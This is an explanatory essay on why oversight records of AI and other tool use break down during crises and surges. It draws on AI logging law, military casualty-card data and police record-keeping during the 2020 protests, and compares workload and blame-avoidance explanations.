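# Why oversight records of AI use break down during crises and surges

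## What an oversight record is, and how one fails

An oversight record is any record that lets someone other than a tool's user check who used it, when, why, on whom, and with what result. Police forces, armies, hospitals and welfare offices have long kept such records for powerful tools. They now need them for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because it helps officials match faces, rank targets and flag benefit claims. The judges, auditors and inspectors who later ask whether an official acted properly were almost never present, so they rely on the record, or on people's recollections if there is no record.

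Oversight records often fail when outsiders most want them. A war, protest, disaster or sudden enforcement campaign can multiply the use of an AI tool within days, and the records of that use then go missing, arrive late or are left unread. People who study the problem disagree about its cause, so they also disagree about the remedy.

### The parts of a record

An oversight record consists of documentation and an automatic log. A person must write the documentation, such as the reason for a search or a report on the use of force. Each time someone uses the system, it adds an entry to the log. Neither part serves as a check until it is reviewed, meaning read by someone with the power to act on it.

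Virginia's law on licence-plate readers, cameras that turn passing plates into searchable data, treats logging searches, recording the reasons for them and checking the records as separate duties. The Code of Virginia's *§ 2.2-5517. Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* defines an "audit trail" that includes the time of each search, the plate number or other data searched, the specific purpose, the case number and the username. The system can supply the time and the username, but the law requires the officer to enter the purpose and the case number in order to search. Each agency must also run an internal audit at least once every 30 days. If an agency let these audits lapse, it could still log every search and its reason without checking any of them.

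The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns of a related mistake in which teams at companies that use AI offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Evidence of oversight would be a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

### A face-recognition search, field by field

Suppose a New York detective has a still of an unknown robber from a shop camera. Under *Facial Recognition* (2026), the published policy of the city's police department (NYPD), the detective sends the still, known as the probe image, to a specially trained investigator with a case or complaint number. This specialist confirms that the request fits one of six authorised uses, and the detective documents that confirmation in the case management system. The software then compares the probe image with a gallery of arrest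 and parole photographs and returns a pool of candidates. The specialist compares each candidate with the image by eye, looking at features such as ears, hairline and scars. Other specialists review any possible match, and a supervisor decides whether to give final approval. An approved match goes into the case file as a "possible match report". It counts only as a lead, and an arrest needs other evidence.

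A full record of that search would hold at least the fields below.

| Field | What the software can record by itself | What only a person can add |
|---|---|---|
| User | The account that logged in | Whether the account's owner was at the keyboard |
| Time | Start and end of the search | Nothing |
| Image | The probe image | Where the image came from |
| Stated reason | That someone filled in the box | The reason itself |
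| Database and software version | Both | Nothing |
| Candidates returned | The whole list, in order | Nothing |
| Human decision | Who clicked "approve" or "reject", and when | Why |
| Outcome | Nothing, unless the system connects to case files | Whether the lead was right, and what happened to the person |

The system records the search itself well, but it does badly with the reason for the search and the outcome. It can require an officer to enter a reason before running a search, but it cannot check whether the reason is true, and an officer in a hurry can type "investigation" two hundred times. The outcome is even harder to record, because nobody knows it on the day of the search.

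Virginia has had to turn these fields into a form. The Virginia State Police and Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Facial Recognition Technology Guide for Agency Reporting Requirements* (2023), written under a law then due to expire on 1 July 2026, asks police agencies for one record per query. Each record covers the user, the date, the case number, which of 14 authorised uses applied, the type of image database, whether the software returned candidates and whether an examiner offered a lead. Agencies have to update the outcome as the investigation proceeds. The statute called for the number of cases closed because of face recognition. According to the guide, no one could separate the search's contribution from the other evidence, so it asks a question agencies can answer instead, which is whether investigators had confirmed by the time the case closed that the person offered as a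 lead was involved.

The record should include the software version because the tool changes. The NYPD updates its algorithms periodically, and the same photograph can produce a different list of candidates after an update. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, calls for a record of the "system in force" at the time of each decision: the model, its instructions and the settings that shaped its behaviour. AI agents, which carry out chains of actions on their own, need an even longer log because one user instruction may set off dozens of steps.

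### How a record fails

Sometimes no one makes a record at all. For example, an officer might run a facial recognition search on a public website or a personal phone, outside the official system, and leave no log or form.

Sometimes the record is written late. *5-08/100.90*, a section of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department manual, requires users of the department's face-recognition system to justify a search "in the event of an audit" by giving its purpose and the circumstances that amounted to reasonable suspicion. Unless another rule requires the reason earlier, users may first write it down months after the search, when they already know how the case ended.

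An incomplete record lacks a field that the checker needs. Under Virginia's guide, an agency that cannot identify the authorised use behind a query must report the query as unauthorised. Queries marked as tests or training exercises need no further details, so an agency could misuse that label to avoid giving them. The guide therefore has auditors check that queries marked this way really were tests.

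Records can also be lost or altered after they are made. They can be lost when a disk breaks, a contract with a supplier ends, or the retention period runs out. Virginia's licence-plate law requires agencies to destroy audit-trail data after two years unless it is still needed for an investigation or court case, so the data may be gone if someone complains in the third year. Alteration is harder to notice than loss, because an edited entry looks like any other unless the log is tamper-evident, meaning that it is built to show later changes. A non-binding guide to AI records from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), covers both problems in its principles. It says records should be available when someone needs to audit them, and their integrity and authenticity should be protected from unauthorised changes.

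A record can also survive intact and go unread. Under NYPD policy, supervisors inspect areas with police computers at least once each tour of duty, but an audit of a particular person's computer activity follows a request from Internal Affairs, a commanding officer or another unit. Nobody is likely to make that request unless they suspect something.

An inspector who requests a file and receives nothing cannot tell whether an officer never wrote it, a server lost it or somebody deleted it. These failures need different remedies, since backups do not help if no one wrote the report. Bouzoukas proposes checking for such failures in advance with a "proof drill", in which a team picks one recent case and tries to rebuild it from timestamped records within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The drill suits ordinary weeks, but the essay does not test whether an organisation that passes it then could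 also pass during a crisis such as a riot.

### Surges and emergencies

A surge is a rapid rise in the use of a tool beyond the level for which an organisation planned its staff, systems and reviewers. Suppose a unit runs 20 face searches a day and spends ten minutes writing up each one. That takes a little over three hours, which one person can manage. At 200 searches a day, the writing takes 33 hours, the full working day of four people, and any reviewer has ten times as much to read. The automatic log adds no work for the users, though it does increase the load on the machines.

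A legal emergency, unlike a surge, is a status that an authority declares, with a start date and legal consequences. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which has applied since 29 May 2026, provides special procedures for checking products during an "internal market emergency". A declaration may trigger an emergency exception, a rule that lets a user skip or postpone a normal safeguard when time is short. Surges and emergencies can occur separately. A police force can triple its searches in the week after a riot while every ordinary rule still applies, and a government can declare an emergency that doesn't change how much a given tool is used. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the other. A missing record is usually a breach in an undeclared surge but may be lawful in a declared emergency.

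### The ordinary duties in the EU's AI Act

The best-known general rules on AI logs are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and apply to "high-risk" systems. Broadly, these are systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote face recognition, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The European Commission's *Article 12*, on record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, it sets minimum fields: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These fields don't include the reason for the use or its outcome. They also don't include the image from a search that found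 nobody, although an inspector might want to see a long run of failed searches for one person.

Article 19, which AESIA's guide reproduces, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Police who run face searches on recorded images must document each use in the police file, show that record to the supervisory authorities on request and submit annual reports. The police file could include the reason and the outcome, which Article 12 leaves out, but Article 26 does not list what the entry must contain. The Act has separate provisions for urgent cases, and some allow approval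 after the system is used.

None of these duties applies yet. The Commission put forward amendments in November 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), and the final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared on 24 July 2026. That was nine days before the original compliance date of 2 August, a margin that the law firm Garrigues called the very last minute. The amending regulation blames late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It leaves the wording of the three articles alone and moves their dates:

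- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

The rules do not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their makers significantly change the design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that bought a face-search system this year and never had it redesigned could therefore use it for more than three years without the Act's logging duties. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may also limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal protection, but this power does not cover Article 26.

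### Counting what is missing

The completeness rate is the share of uses that left the required record, or *R*/*U*, where *U* is the number of uses and *R* is the number that left a record. *U* is hard to measure because it includes uses that left no record. An organisation that counts its uses by counting its records is dividing *R* by *R*, so it will always score 100%.

A surge makes the error worse. Suppose a force runs 100 searches in an ordinary month and records 95 of them, then runs 1,000 in a crisis month and records 600. Completeness falls from 95% to 60%, but someone who sees only the number of records rise from 95 to 600 might think the force has become more diligent about keeping them.

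The Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 0 total queries for the year. Nothing suggests that the figure is wrong, but the report would look the same if the force had run searches and recorded none of them. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) has the same limit statewide, since it analyses figures that police departments collected and posted themselves.

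Auditors can check whether the records are complete by comparing them with a count of uses that does not depend on the people who write them. The supplier's server logs might provide that count, or its invoices if it charges per search. Virginia's reporting guide treats all searches for one person on one day as a single query, but also asks for the number of searches, so that auditors can reconcile the reported queries with the system's own total. This check is only partly independent, because the agency holds both the officers' count and the software's.

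When no full count exists, the total can sometimes be estimated from two partial lists. If one list holds 300 uses, another holds 200, and 100 appear on both, then half of the second list is also on the first. If the lists are independent, the first holds about half of all uses, so the total is about 600. Independence is doubtful in a crisis, because the most chaotic incidents tend to be missing from both lists. The estimated total is then too low, and the record-keeping looks more complete than it was.

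Even a sound count does not show that the crisis caused the gap. To show that, a researcher needs the same organisation's completeness rates before and during the crisis, based on the same definition of a use, and few studies have both. Much of the available evidence comes from policing, battlefield medicine and surveillance, where people have kept and counted records for longer than anyone has for AI. Findings about unwritten paperwork in those fields should apply fairly well to the reasons and outcomes that a person must still write, but less well to the times, images and candidate lists that software records automatically.

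There are four competing explanations for why records fail in a surge. The first is that people in an emergency have no time to write, so they skip the paperwork to get the task done. The second is that people avoid making or keeping records that others could use against them. The third is that the fault lies much earlier, with designers and buyers, because no one built a record of AI use into the system. People who hold the fourth view accept a temporary gap because they think speed comes first in an emergency and oversight can follow.

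## First view: people in an emergency have no time to write

The simplest explanation for a missing record is that nobody had time to write it. People who hold this view don't suspect the tool's user of hiding anything.

### The arithmetic of a busy shift

Suppose each use of a tool requires a 15-minute report. Ten uses in a 12-hour shift would take two and a half hours to write up, which is tedious but possible. Sixty uses would take 15 hours, which is longer than the shift.

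The uses themselves also take time, and in an emergency they come first. If a shift has *T* minutes, and each of *n* uses takes *u* minutes to carry out and *w* minutes to write up, the highest completeness rate one person can reach is

(*T* − *n* × *u*) / (*n* × *w*)

up to a maximum of 100%. With a 720-minute shift and five minutes per use, one person can just keep up with 36 uses. At 60 uses, 300 minutes go on the uses and 420 remain, enough for 28 reports. The table gives the ceiling at several workloads, along with the effect of a shorter form or a second person who only writes.

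| Uses in a 12-hour shift | One person, 15-minute report | One person, 2-minute form | User plus full-time writer, 15-minute report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 36 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 120 | 7% | 50% | 47% |

These ceilings are for people who never take a break and want to record everything. Someone facing 60 uses could write the other 32 reports later, but that would take eight hours. They might catch up by the end of the week after a one-day surge, but in a surge that lasts a month they fall another eight hours behind every shift.

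If workload is the main cause, records should be less complete as volume rises, and shorter forms or extra staff should fix this. Records should also be mostly complete on quiet days, so a unit that leaves most of them unwritten in a slow week has some other problem.

### Missing cards on the battlefield

Battlefield medicine is a good test of this view because the record mainly helps the side that makes it, whereas a police officer may gain from leaving a use-of-force report unwritten. A US medic is supposed to note a casualty's injuries and treatment on a short form, the casualty card, and attach it to the patient before evacuation. The next team relies on the card, so leaving it blank puts a comrade at risk. *From Paper to Digital Medical Documentation in the Field* (Hadar, Shimon and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases in which casualties received the same drug more than once because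 of poor documentation and communication.

Some fear of scrutiny exists even here. In 2013 a senior US military surgeon in Afghanistan declined to make the official battlefield trauma guidelines the standard of care. *Saving Lives on the Battlefield (Part II)* (Sauer, Robinson and colleagues, 2014) reports that the surgeon worried the phrase "standard of care" would invite scrutiny of "a bunch of 19 year olds with little training". Still, the gaps are very large, and concealment is unlikely to explain most of them.

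Between July 2013 and March 2014, 363 US casualties in Afghanistan should have had a card, but only 24 (7%) had one in their electronic record. The military's trauma staff identified the 363 from US Central Command's daily casualty reports, then searched each patient's record for a scanned card. Their count of casualties therefore didn't depend on the cards, whereas few police forces have an independent count of their face searches. The figure of 24 is less reliable, because a card counted as missing if a medic filled it in but it was lost with the patient's clothing. Casualties also counted as having no card if medics wrote notes directly on their chests, as some units preferred. Of the 24 cards found, 21 were complete.

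The Israeli army did little better in Gaza in 2014, when only 82 of 704 casualties (12%) reached hospital with any record of their treatment in the field. Evacuation crews had written most of those records, so the share with a record from the place of injury was even lower. The Israeli and American figures don't reliably show which army kept better records, because the Israeli one counts any field record that arrived with the patient, while the American one counts a particular card in a particular database.

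Neither figure comes with a peacetime baseline, and longer American series don't supply one because they are also from wartime. *A Study of Prehospital Medical Documentation by Military Medical Providers* (McGarry, Mott and Kotwal, 2015) reports that 18.6% of US casualties in Afghanistan and 25.4% in Iraq had any pre-hospital data recorded between 2002 and mid-2009. For Afghanistan in 2012, it gives 14.7%, citing a personal communication.

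### Two minutes at the wrong moment

The card itself is quick to fill in. Therien, Andrews and colleagues (2014), in *An Observational Study Assessing Completion Time and Accuracy*, timed 728 trainee army medics filling in its minimum required fields. The trainees averaged less than a minute with more than 90% accuracy in a classroom, and nearly two minutes with 85% accuracy in simulated combat. The two-minute form in the table above is about as long as this card.

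Medics can spare two minutes per casualty over a whole day, so their total workload cannot explain why 93% of the cards were missing. A shortage of time during treatment is a better explanation. *Demonstrating Tactical Combat Casualty Care in Simulated Environments* (Little, Rivera-Nichols and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample timeline of one simulated casualty that lasts just under 22 minutes. Documentation takes up 354 seconds of it, or 27%, in four stretches that partly overlap with treatment. A medic with one patient can probably find that time, but when two patients are bleeding at once, documentation takes time away from treating them. The medic cannot leave the card until the evening either, because it has to go with the patient.

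Army medical trainers, many of whom had served as front-line medics, gave much the same account. A member of the US trauma team asked 60 of them why medics weren't using the cards. Their main reasons were multiple casualties, fast helicopters and the need to complete the mission. But many also said that nobody enforced the rule, and many admitted they had not even tried to fill in the card. It is hard to know how much weight to give each answer, because lack of time is a more comfortable reason to give a colleague than lack of enforcement, and both may be true.

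### Israel's digital casualty card

If writing time is the problem, a faster form should help. The Israeli army tried one during the war that began in October 2023. It had spent the previous five years developing a networked system with medical sensors, but that system was not ready when the war started. A medical corps team and volunteers from the software company K Health built a much simpler one and had a first version in pilot use within two weeks.

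The medic enters the details on a rugged tablet, tapping injured areas on a drawing of the body and choosing treatments from lists. Some data, such as vital signs, still have to be typed. For security reasons the tablets cannot connect to a network, so the developers had to find another way to pass the record on, and it took them three attempts:

- In the first version, one tablet scanned a QR code on another. Lining them up took too long in combat.
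- The second used near-field communication, the short-range radio in contactless bank cards. Teams still had to bring their tablets together, sometimes under fire.
- The third put a memory chip in a plastic tag that hangs around the casualty's neck. Each team along the route can read the tag and add to it.

The army distributed about 700 tablets of the third version, 200 of them for training, and 3,000 tags. It started with evacuation units, then extended the system to combat units. An instructor visited front-line units to teach medics and reported their complaints to the developers.

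Between 27 October 2023 and 20 June 2024, 1,175 of 2,984 casualties in the Gaza ground operation (39%) arrived with a digital record, more than three times the 2014 rate. The records were also reasonably complete, at least on the one point that is easy to check, since only 36 lacked a cause of injury.

The 39% is hard to interpret because the total of 2,984 includes casualties whose medics had not yet received a tablet. The figure therefore reflects both the speed of the rollout and the willingness of medics to use the system. Hadar and colleagues say that coverage rose over time but don't give monthly rates. The 39% is also an undercount, because staff had to copy each record into the trauma registry by hand and had not finished. During the heaviest fighting the army collected data only selectively, so the evidence is thinnest for the weeks most relevant to a surge.

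Along with a quicker form, medics got training and visits from an instructor, and senior officers backed the project, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from saving time. Hadar and colleagues concede that the human causes of poor compliance remain, since medics must still enter the data themselves.

### Sensors instead of writing

The US Army wants medics to do almost no writing. Its Telemedicine and Advanced Technology Research Center began a project on "passive" documentation in May 2023. The medic wears a microphone, a video camera and wrist sensors that track hand movements. Electronic tags record which supplies leave the bag, and monitors record the patient's vital signs. Software is then meant to work out what the medic did and fill in the casualty card. Paper was still in use in 2026, when DefenseScoop described the effort to replace it in *U.S. military trying to shed 'paper-based'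 triage systems*.

The software has to learn from examples, and there are almost none from real combat because so many cards are missing. Little and colleagues report that only 10% of roughly 30,000 documented casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan had any pre-hospital documentation, and 1% or fewer had enough to guide the next team. The researchers therefore stage injuries with actors and mannequins at five sites, using six scripted scenarios. Two people watch each recording and mark when every task starts and stops. If their timings overlap by less than 80%, they discuss the task and mark it again. The researchers planned to label about 2,500 procedures by March 2025 and to have software that could fill in every field of the card by September 2025.

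Results since then have been modest. Lee, Little and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Assessment Methodology and End-to-End Framework*, tested software for the project's three main tasks of recognising treatments, recognising medical objects and locating injuries. How well it detected treatments varied between procedures and between simulations. On injury location, recall was consistently higher than precision, so the software reported injuries that weren't there more often than it missed real ones. Such false entries are awkward in a record that others will rely on, because with a blank, readers can at least see that something is missing.

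A separate Army-funded team at the company Design Interactive works from audio and from video shot by a camera on the medic. The team's paper, *Temporal Scene Understanding for Real-time DD Form 1380 Support* (Whirlow, Austin and colleagues, 2026), reports that tracking the position of the medic's hands raised recognition accuracy from 25.3% to 37.7% in preliminary tests. The medic reviews and edits each entry before accepting it, and at that accuracy, checking the entries could take as long as writing the card. More training material may help. *EgoMAGIC* (VanVoorst, Walczak and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,355 videos of 50 field procedures, compared with 200 videos of five procedures in an earlier collection.

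AI tools used in offices, such as face-search software, do not need such sensors because they can log their own use. But those logs would not record why someone ran a search, just as even a perfect sensor system would record that a medic applied a tourniquet but not why.

### Emergency teams that do keep records

Some doctors record nearly everything while treating badly injured patients. Kruger (2013), in *The Scandinavian pre-hospital physician and documentation of clinical data*, followed 16 physician-staffed emergency services in Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland for four weeks. The doctors had to record seven measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, both on reaching the patient and at handover. Of 519 trauma missions, 131 involved severe illness or injury, and the records for these patients were generally more complete than the rest. Kruger concludes that nearly 100% completeness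 is achievable even in severe cases.

This is the reverse of what a simple workload account predicts, since the sickest patients need the most work. But the doctors spent longer with them. The median time was 38 minutes for severe cases and 26 for the rest in Norway, and 53 and 12 in Finland. The doctors also knew that researchers wanted the data, and the study covered four weeks of ordinary service rather than a mass-casualty event. Kruger has shown that severity alone does not prevent record-keeping, but not whether a doctor with five severe patients at once could keep up the records.

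A German hospital came closer to testing the effect of a spare pair of hands. At the University Hospital of Magdeburg, a nurse trained in documentation kept the trauma-room records on weekdays between 07:00 and 17:00 in 2016. At other times a physician did it. Lucas, Mathieu and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of a qualified medical documentation assistant on trauma room management*, compared the results for 251 patients:

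| Who kept the record | Patients | Median share of required items complete | Median time to whole-body CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation assistant, daytime | 56 | 74.5% | 19 minutes |
| Physician, daytime | 86 | 26.9% | 24 minutes |
| Physician, night | 109 | 30.8% | 24.5 minutes |

Injuries were similarly severe in the three groups, and the faster scans suggest that the better records did not worsen patients' care. But the hospital did not assign patients to the groups at random, and weekday daytime may differ from weekends and nights in other ways.

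The assistant may have brought skill as well as time. The same nurse entered the cases in the national trauma registry and so knew exactly which items it required. When no assistant was present, the hospital took one physician away from treatment to write, and more than 60% of the items still went unrecorded. Those physicians had time to write, but they seem to have lacked practice with the form or a reason to care about it.

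### The Rangers, and an order nobody enforced

The 75th Ranger Regiment, a US special operations unit, is the hardest case for the workload view to explain. It fought in the same wars as the units with almost no cards, yet McGarry and colleagues report that it documented the pre-hospital care of 74% of its casualties between 2001 and 2010. The rate was nearly 100% by March 2013, according to a personal communication. McGarry and colleagues credit unit leaders who treated documentation as their own responsibility and made it a high priority.

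The regiment had designed its own casualty card in 1999, and it trained every soldier in battlefield first aid. *Eliminating Preventable Death on the Battlefield* (Kotwal, Montgomery and colleagues, 2011) describes a commander-directed system in which casualty registry data continually fed back into practice, so medics could see what their cards were for. Workload may still explain some of this success, because soldiers without medical roles provided much of the care, which would leave medics more time to write. Rangers are also a selected force, and an ordinary infantry battalion might not do as well under the same rules.

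In July 2013 the US commander in Afghanistan ordered medics to complete a card for every casualty, so ordinary units had rules too. When Sauer and colleagues visited 26 front-line aid stations that winter, 77% said they had implemented the order, but compliance was 8% according to the trauma team's data. Leaders the team contacted directly often said they had never heard of the requirement, and staff at one aid station complained that units could not order the cards through the medical supply system. The visits took place during a seasonal lull in the fighting, when medics should have had more time than usual.

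The same order required an after-action report, which was longer than the card but not due until 72 hours after the injury. According to the trauma team's final count, medics submitted reports for 4 of 49 casualties in October 2013, 17 of 38 in November, 20 of 24 in January and 21 of 22 in February. The team's earlier tally was lower, at 9% to 23% from August to December. Sauer and colleagues say compliance improved only once the team began checking reports against a separate list of casualties and telling senior commanders which reports were missing.

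Casualties were falling over the same months, so medics also had less to write. But the number of casualties fell by only about a fifth between October and November, while the share with a report rose from 8% to 45%, so the lighter load is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Chasing medics for reports probably explains more of it. Chasing works less well for cards, which are of little use once the patient has gone.

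### How far workload carries over to AI

Most AI records resemble the after-action report more than the casualty card. A police officer can usually describe the outcome of a face search days later, so a short surge should make that part of the record late, not missing. The reason for the search is more like the casualty card, because an officer who writes it after seeing the result can no longer give a reliable account of what they knew beforehand. It is also the field officers are most likely to put off in a rush.

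Lack of time is a poor excuse for missing records in ordinary weeks. Supervisors can do a lot to reduce these gaps by telling people the rule, making the form easy to find and following up when a record does not arrive. The Afghan reports improved within months without new technology.

A large surge is different, because past a certain volume, attention from superiors cannot give staff enough time to write. In the example at the start, one person with 120 uses and a 15-minute report cannot report more than 7% of them. Pressing that person for all 120 would probably produce 120 very short reports. An organisation has to shorten the form or find more writers before the surge. Magdeburg's assistant worked ten hours a day, five days a week, and most of the hospital's trauma patients arrived outside those hours.

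## Second view: people avoid records that could be used against them

People who hold the second view think many of the gaps arise because officials skip or spoil records that could get them into trouble, and do so more often when they expect nobody to notice. Unlike a medic's casualty card, which helps a comrade, a police officer's use-of-force report may become the main evidence for that officer's dismissal.

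### What an officer gains from a blank form

Suppose an officer has hit a protester with a baton and isn't sure a supervisor would approve. To use invented figures, say 10% of officers who report such a blow are punished for it. An officer who keeps quiet is punished only if someone finds out another way, such as through a complaint or a bystander's video. If that happens 20% of the time in an ordinary week, reporting is safer. In a riot at night, among hundreds of officers in the same helmets, it might happen only 2% of the time, which would make keeping quiet safer.

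Let *r* be the chance that a report leads to punishment, *q* the chance that someone discovers an unreported use, *D* the penalty for the use itself and *F* the extra penalty for hiding it. An officer who cares only about avoiding punishment will skip the report when

*q* × (*D* + *F*) < *r* × *D*

A crisis lowers *q*. A police chief can try to make up for that by raising *F*, the penalty for hiding a blow, but with *q* at 2%, as in the riot, *F* would have to be more than four times the penalty for striking the blow.

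The workload argument predicts that busy people will leave out whatever takes time to record, whereas people avoiding blame would leave out whatever might incriminate them, including things that take no time to record. They may even go to some trouble to do it. They also have reason to write up the uses of force that make them look good, so the surviving records would make their authors look better than the missing ones would.

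In the city's *Lessons Learned*, complaint investigators in Portland, Oregon, reported that officers who wrote little or skipped their reports were more likely to escape accountability, because thin paperwork was less likely to trigger an investigation. This shows that officers could benefit from writing less or nothing, but not how many did so for that reason.

### Five reviews of the 2020 protests

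On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the United States within days. Police used far more force than usual and made far more arrests. Chicago police made 614 arrests on 31 May, against a daily average of 177 between 2014 and 2022, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Inquiry on CPD's Preparedness for Mass Gatherings* (2024). Official reviewers in several cities later tried to work out what officers had done:

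- In Denver, the city's Independent Monitor examined the first five days. Westword reports that the monitor's team went through footage from body cameras, street cameras and a helicopter, along with radio traffic and police documents, and interviewed dozens of officers.
- In Chicago, the inspector general covered 29 May to 7 June. The office interviewed more than 70 people and watched more than 100 hours of body-camera footage, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Police Botched Response to Protests, Unrest After George Floyd's Death*.
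- In Cleveland, monitors who oversee a court-backed reform agreement searched the police force-reporting system for protest incidents between 30 May and 12 June. They describe the results in the Cleveland Police Monitoring Team's *Ninth Semiannual Report* (2021).
- In Portland, the complaint investigators looked back at more than 100 nights of protest and more than 160 misconduct investigations.
- In New York, a civilian agency that investigates complaints against the police analysed 321 complaints and was able to investigate 226 of them fully. Its findings are in the Civilian Complaint Review Board's *2020 NYC Protests*.

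None of these reviewers had a complete count of the uses of force, so they could not calculate what share had been recorded. They worked from officers' reports, available video and complaints, so their reviews omit any force that did not appear in at least one of these sources.

### Covered badges

The clearest evidence of avoidance comes from New York, where officers covered their shield numbers with mourning bands, which honour dead colleagues. At a candlelight vigil in Brooklyn on 6 June, a woman asked an officer to uncover her number, and the officer ignored her and walked away. The woman could describe the officer's race, height and build, but investigators never identified the officer. Across all the protest complaints, the board upheld 31 allegations that officers had hidden their shield numbers or refused to give their names or numbers. It saw the practice so often that it created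 a separate category of misconduct for it.

A shortage of time cannot explain this, because hiding a badge number takes an extra step. But officers may have had motives other than avoiding discipline. *Chicago Police Hid Names, Badge and Failed to Use Body Cams* (Decendario, Kher and Martinez, 2021) reports that officers told the inspector general they had covered their badges to protect their families. Axios' *Watchdog report criticizes Chicago Police Department's response to BLM protests* (2021) mentions a fear of being targeted on social media. Both are still reasons to avoid a record that others could use against you, but these officers feared members of the public, not investigators.

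Wearing a number instead of a name can ease an officer's fear for their family. Portland supervisors let officers replace their nametags with numbers, which investigators could still use to identify them if someone kept a list of who wore which number. In New York, officers hid their numbers. Fear for their families explains that less well, although a determined person can sometimes use a number to find a name.

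According to the Denver Police Department's *Response to the Office of the Independent Monitor's Review of DPD's Response*, protective gear unintentionally covered officers' names and numbers. The department ordered new plates for the gear, and by 25 November 2020 every officer could display them. That explanation is believable for a padded vest worn over a uniform, but it would not excuse a band across a badge. Even accidental covering can hurt a complainant's case. Of the 56 protest complaints Denver had closed by the time of the monitor's report, investigators had declined 20 partly because they could not identify the officers, according to Denver7's *Report highlights Denver PD's poor communication and recordkeeping, use of force during protests*.

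### Rosters nobody kept

For the first four days of the George Floyd protests, Denver police commanders kept no list of which officers were working or where. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found in *OIG Finds That Chicago's Response to George Floyd Protests and Unrest Included Breakdowns* (2021) that the city's police department had kept no systematic record of where or when it sent people. One New York precinct produced a roster, but most of its 59 pages were illegible.

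These gaps look more like poor planning than avoidance. Street officers do not write the roster and cannot stop a commander from writing one. Commanders might benefit from a missing roster months later, but on the night they need it more than anyone, because they have to know where officers are to direct them. Denver had only 150 to 200 officers for the first day and put them all on one radio channel, which was soon so busy that the command centre at times could not get through. Axios' *Confidential memos raise new questions about response to George Floyd protests* (2022) quotes interviews in which senior Denver officers described a "total leadership failure". Block Club Chicago (2021) reported that Chicago officers had gone years without training in mass arrests, and that some compared the department's strategy to "whack-a-mole".

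The Denver police say their roster system did not work under such extraordinary circumstances. They later concluded that their existing staffing software could do the job. So they had the means to keep a roster but lacked a plan for using it at short notice.

Poor planning by commanders still makes avoidance easier for everyone else, because it lowers *q*. On 31 May a witness in Manhattan photographed a police van and its licence plate as the van drove through a crowd of protesters. The NYPD could say which precinct the van belonged to but had kept no log of who took it out, so nobody identified the driver. In the Bronx, investigators read the shield numbers on riot helmets in body-camera footage and interviewed the officers assigned those numbers. NYPD records confirmed that these officers had been elsewhere in the city, and the officers could not explain who had their helmets.

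### Cameras left off, or left at the station

On 1 June Denver finally had a roster of 150 to 200 officers, but it could produce body-camera video from only 38 of them. The police arrested 124 people that night. Higher ranks did not have to wear cameras, but they made up only about 28% of the Denver officers on duty on 30 May. If their share was similar on 1 June, 108 to 144 officers should have had video, and at best about a third did. The monitor knew of no reason why officers had not recorded more of the arrests.

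The Chicago inspector general found that only 269 of 1,519 protest-related arrest reports (18%) noted that body-camera video existed. Filming was probably more common than that, because Chicago's rules for mass arrests let one officer make the arrest while others transport and process the person, so whoever completed the report may not have known whether a camera was running. But the department also sent many officers out without cameras, and it began reminding officers to use them only after the major clashes.

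In Cleveland, 18 of the 29 officers who reported using force had video of it. The city had bought riot gear for the 2016 Republican National Convention, and the gear apparently had nowhere to attach a camera. One officer wrote that the squad was ordered to leave their cameras at the station for this reason. Officers who obey such an order aren't avoiding a record. The fault lies with whoever had four years to find a way to attach cameras to the gear and didn't. The monitors make much the same point in milder terms.

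New York's investigators found that some officers failed to switch on their cameras when the rules required it, and that some cameras ran out of battery on long shifts. The board referred 101 instances of possible camera misuse to the police department. An officer who leaves a working camera off may be hiding something or may have forgotten in the confusion. Cameras that switch on automatically would remove that doubt.

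Video can also help officers. The Cleveland monitors used it to confirm many officers' accounts that protesters hit them with hard objects before the officers first used pepper spray. An officer with a good case therefore has a reason to record, so the incentive argument applies only to officers who think the record will hurt them or can't tell in advance whether it will.

After the protests, Denver's police said they would compare the roster with the uploaded videos at the end of each protest shift. This raises *q* directly, because an officer with no video will be noticed even if nobody complains. The US trauma team in Afghanistan used the same method when it checked reports against a separate list of casualties.

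### Force reports that came late

Many Denver officers did not file force reports until nearly two weeks after the events. The police department defends the delay with the workload argument from the previous section. It says that making officers stop to write during the violence would have put everyone in danger, and that their shifts were too long for them to write at the end. This is convincing for the first few nights but weaker for the second week, because the worst of the violence was over after five days. The department's crowd manual also contained nothing about reporting force, so some officers may not have known what they were required to report.

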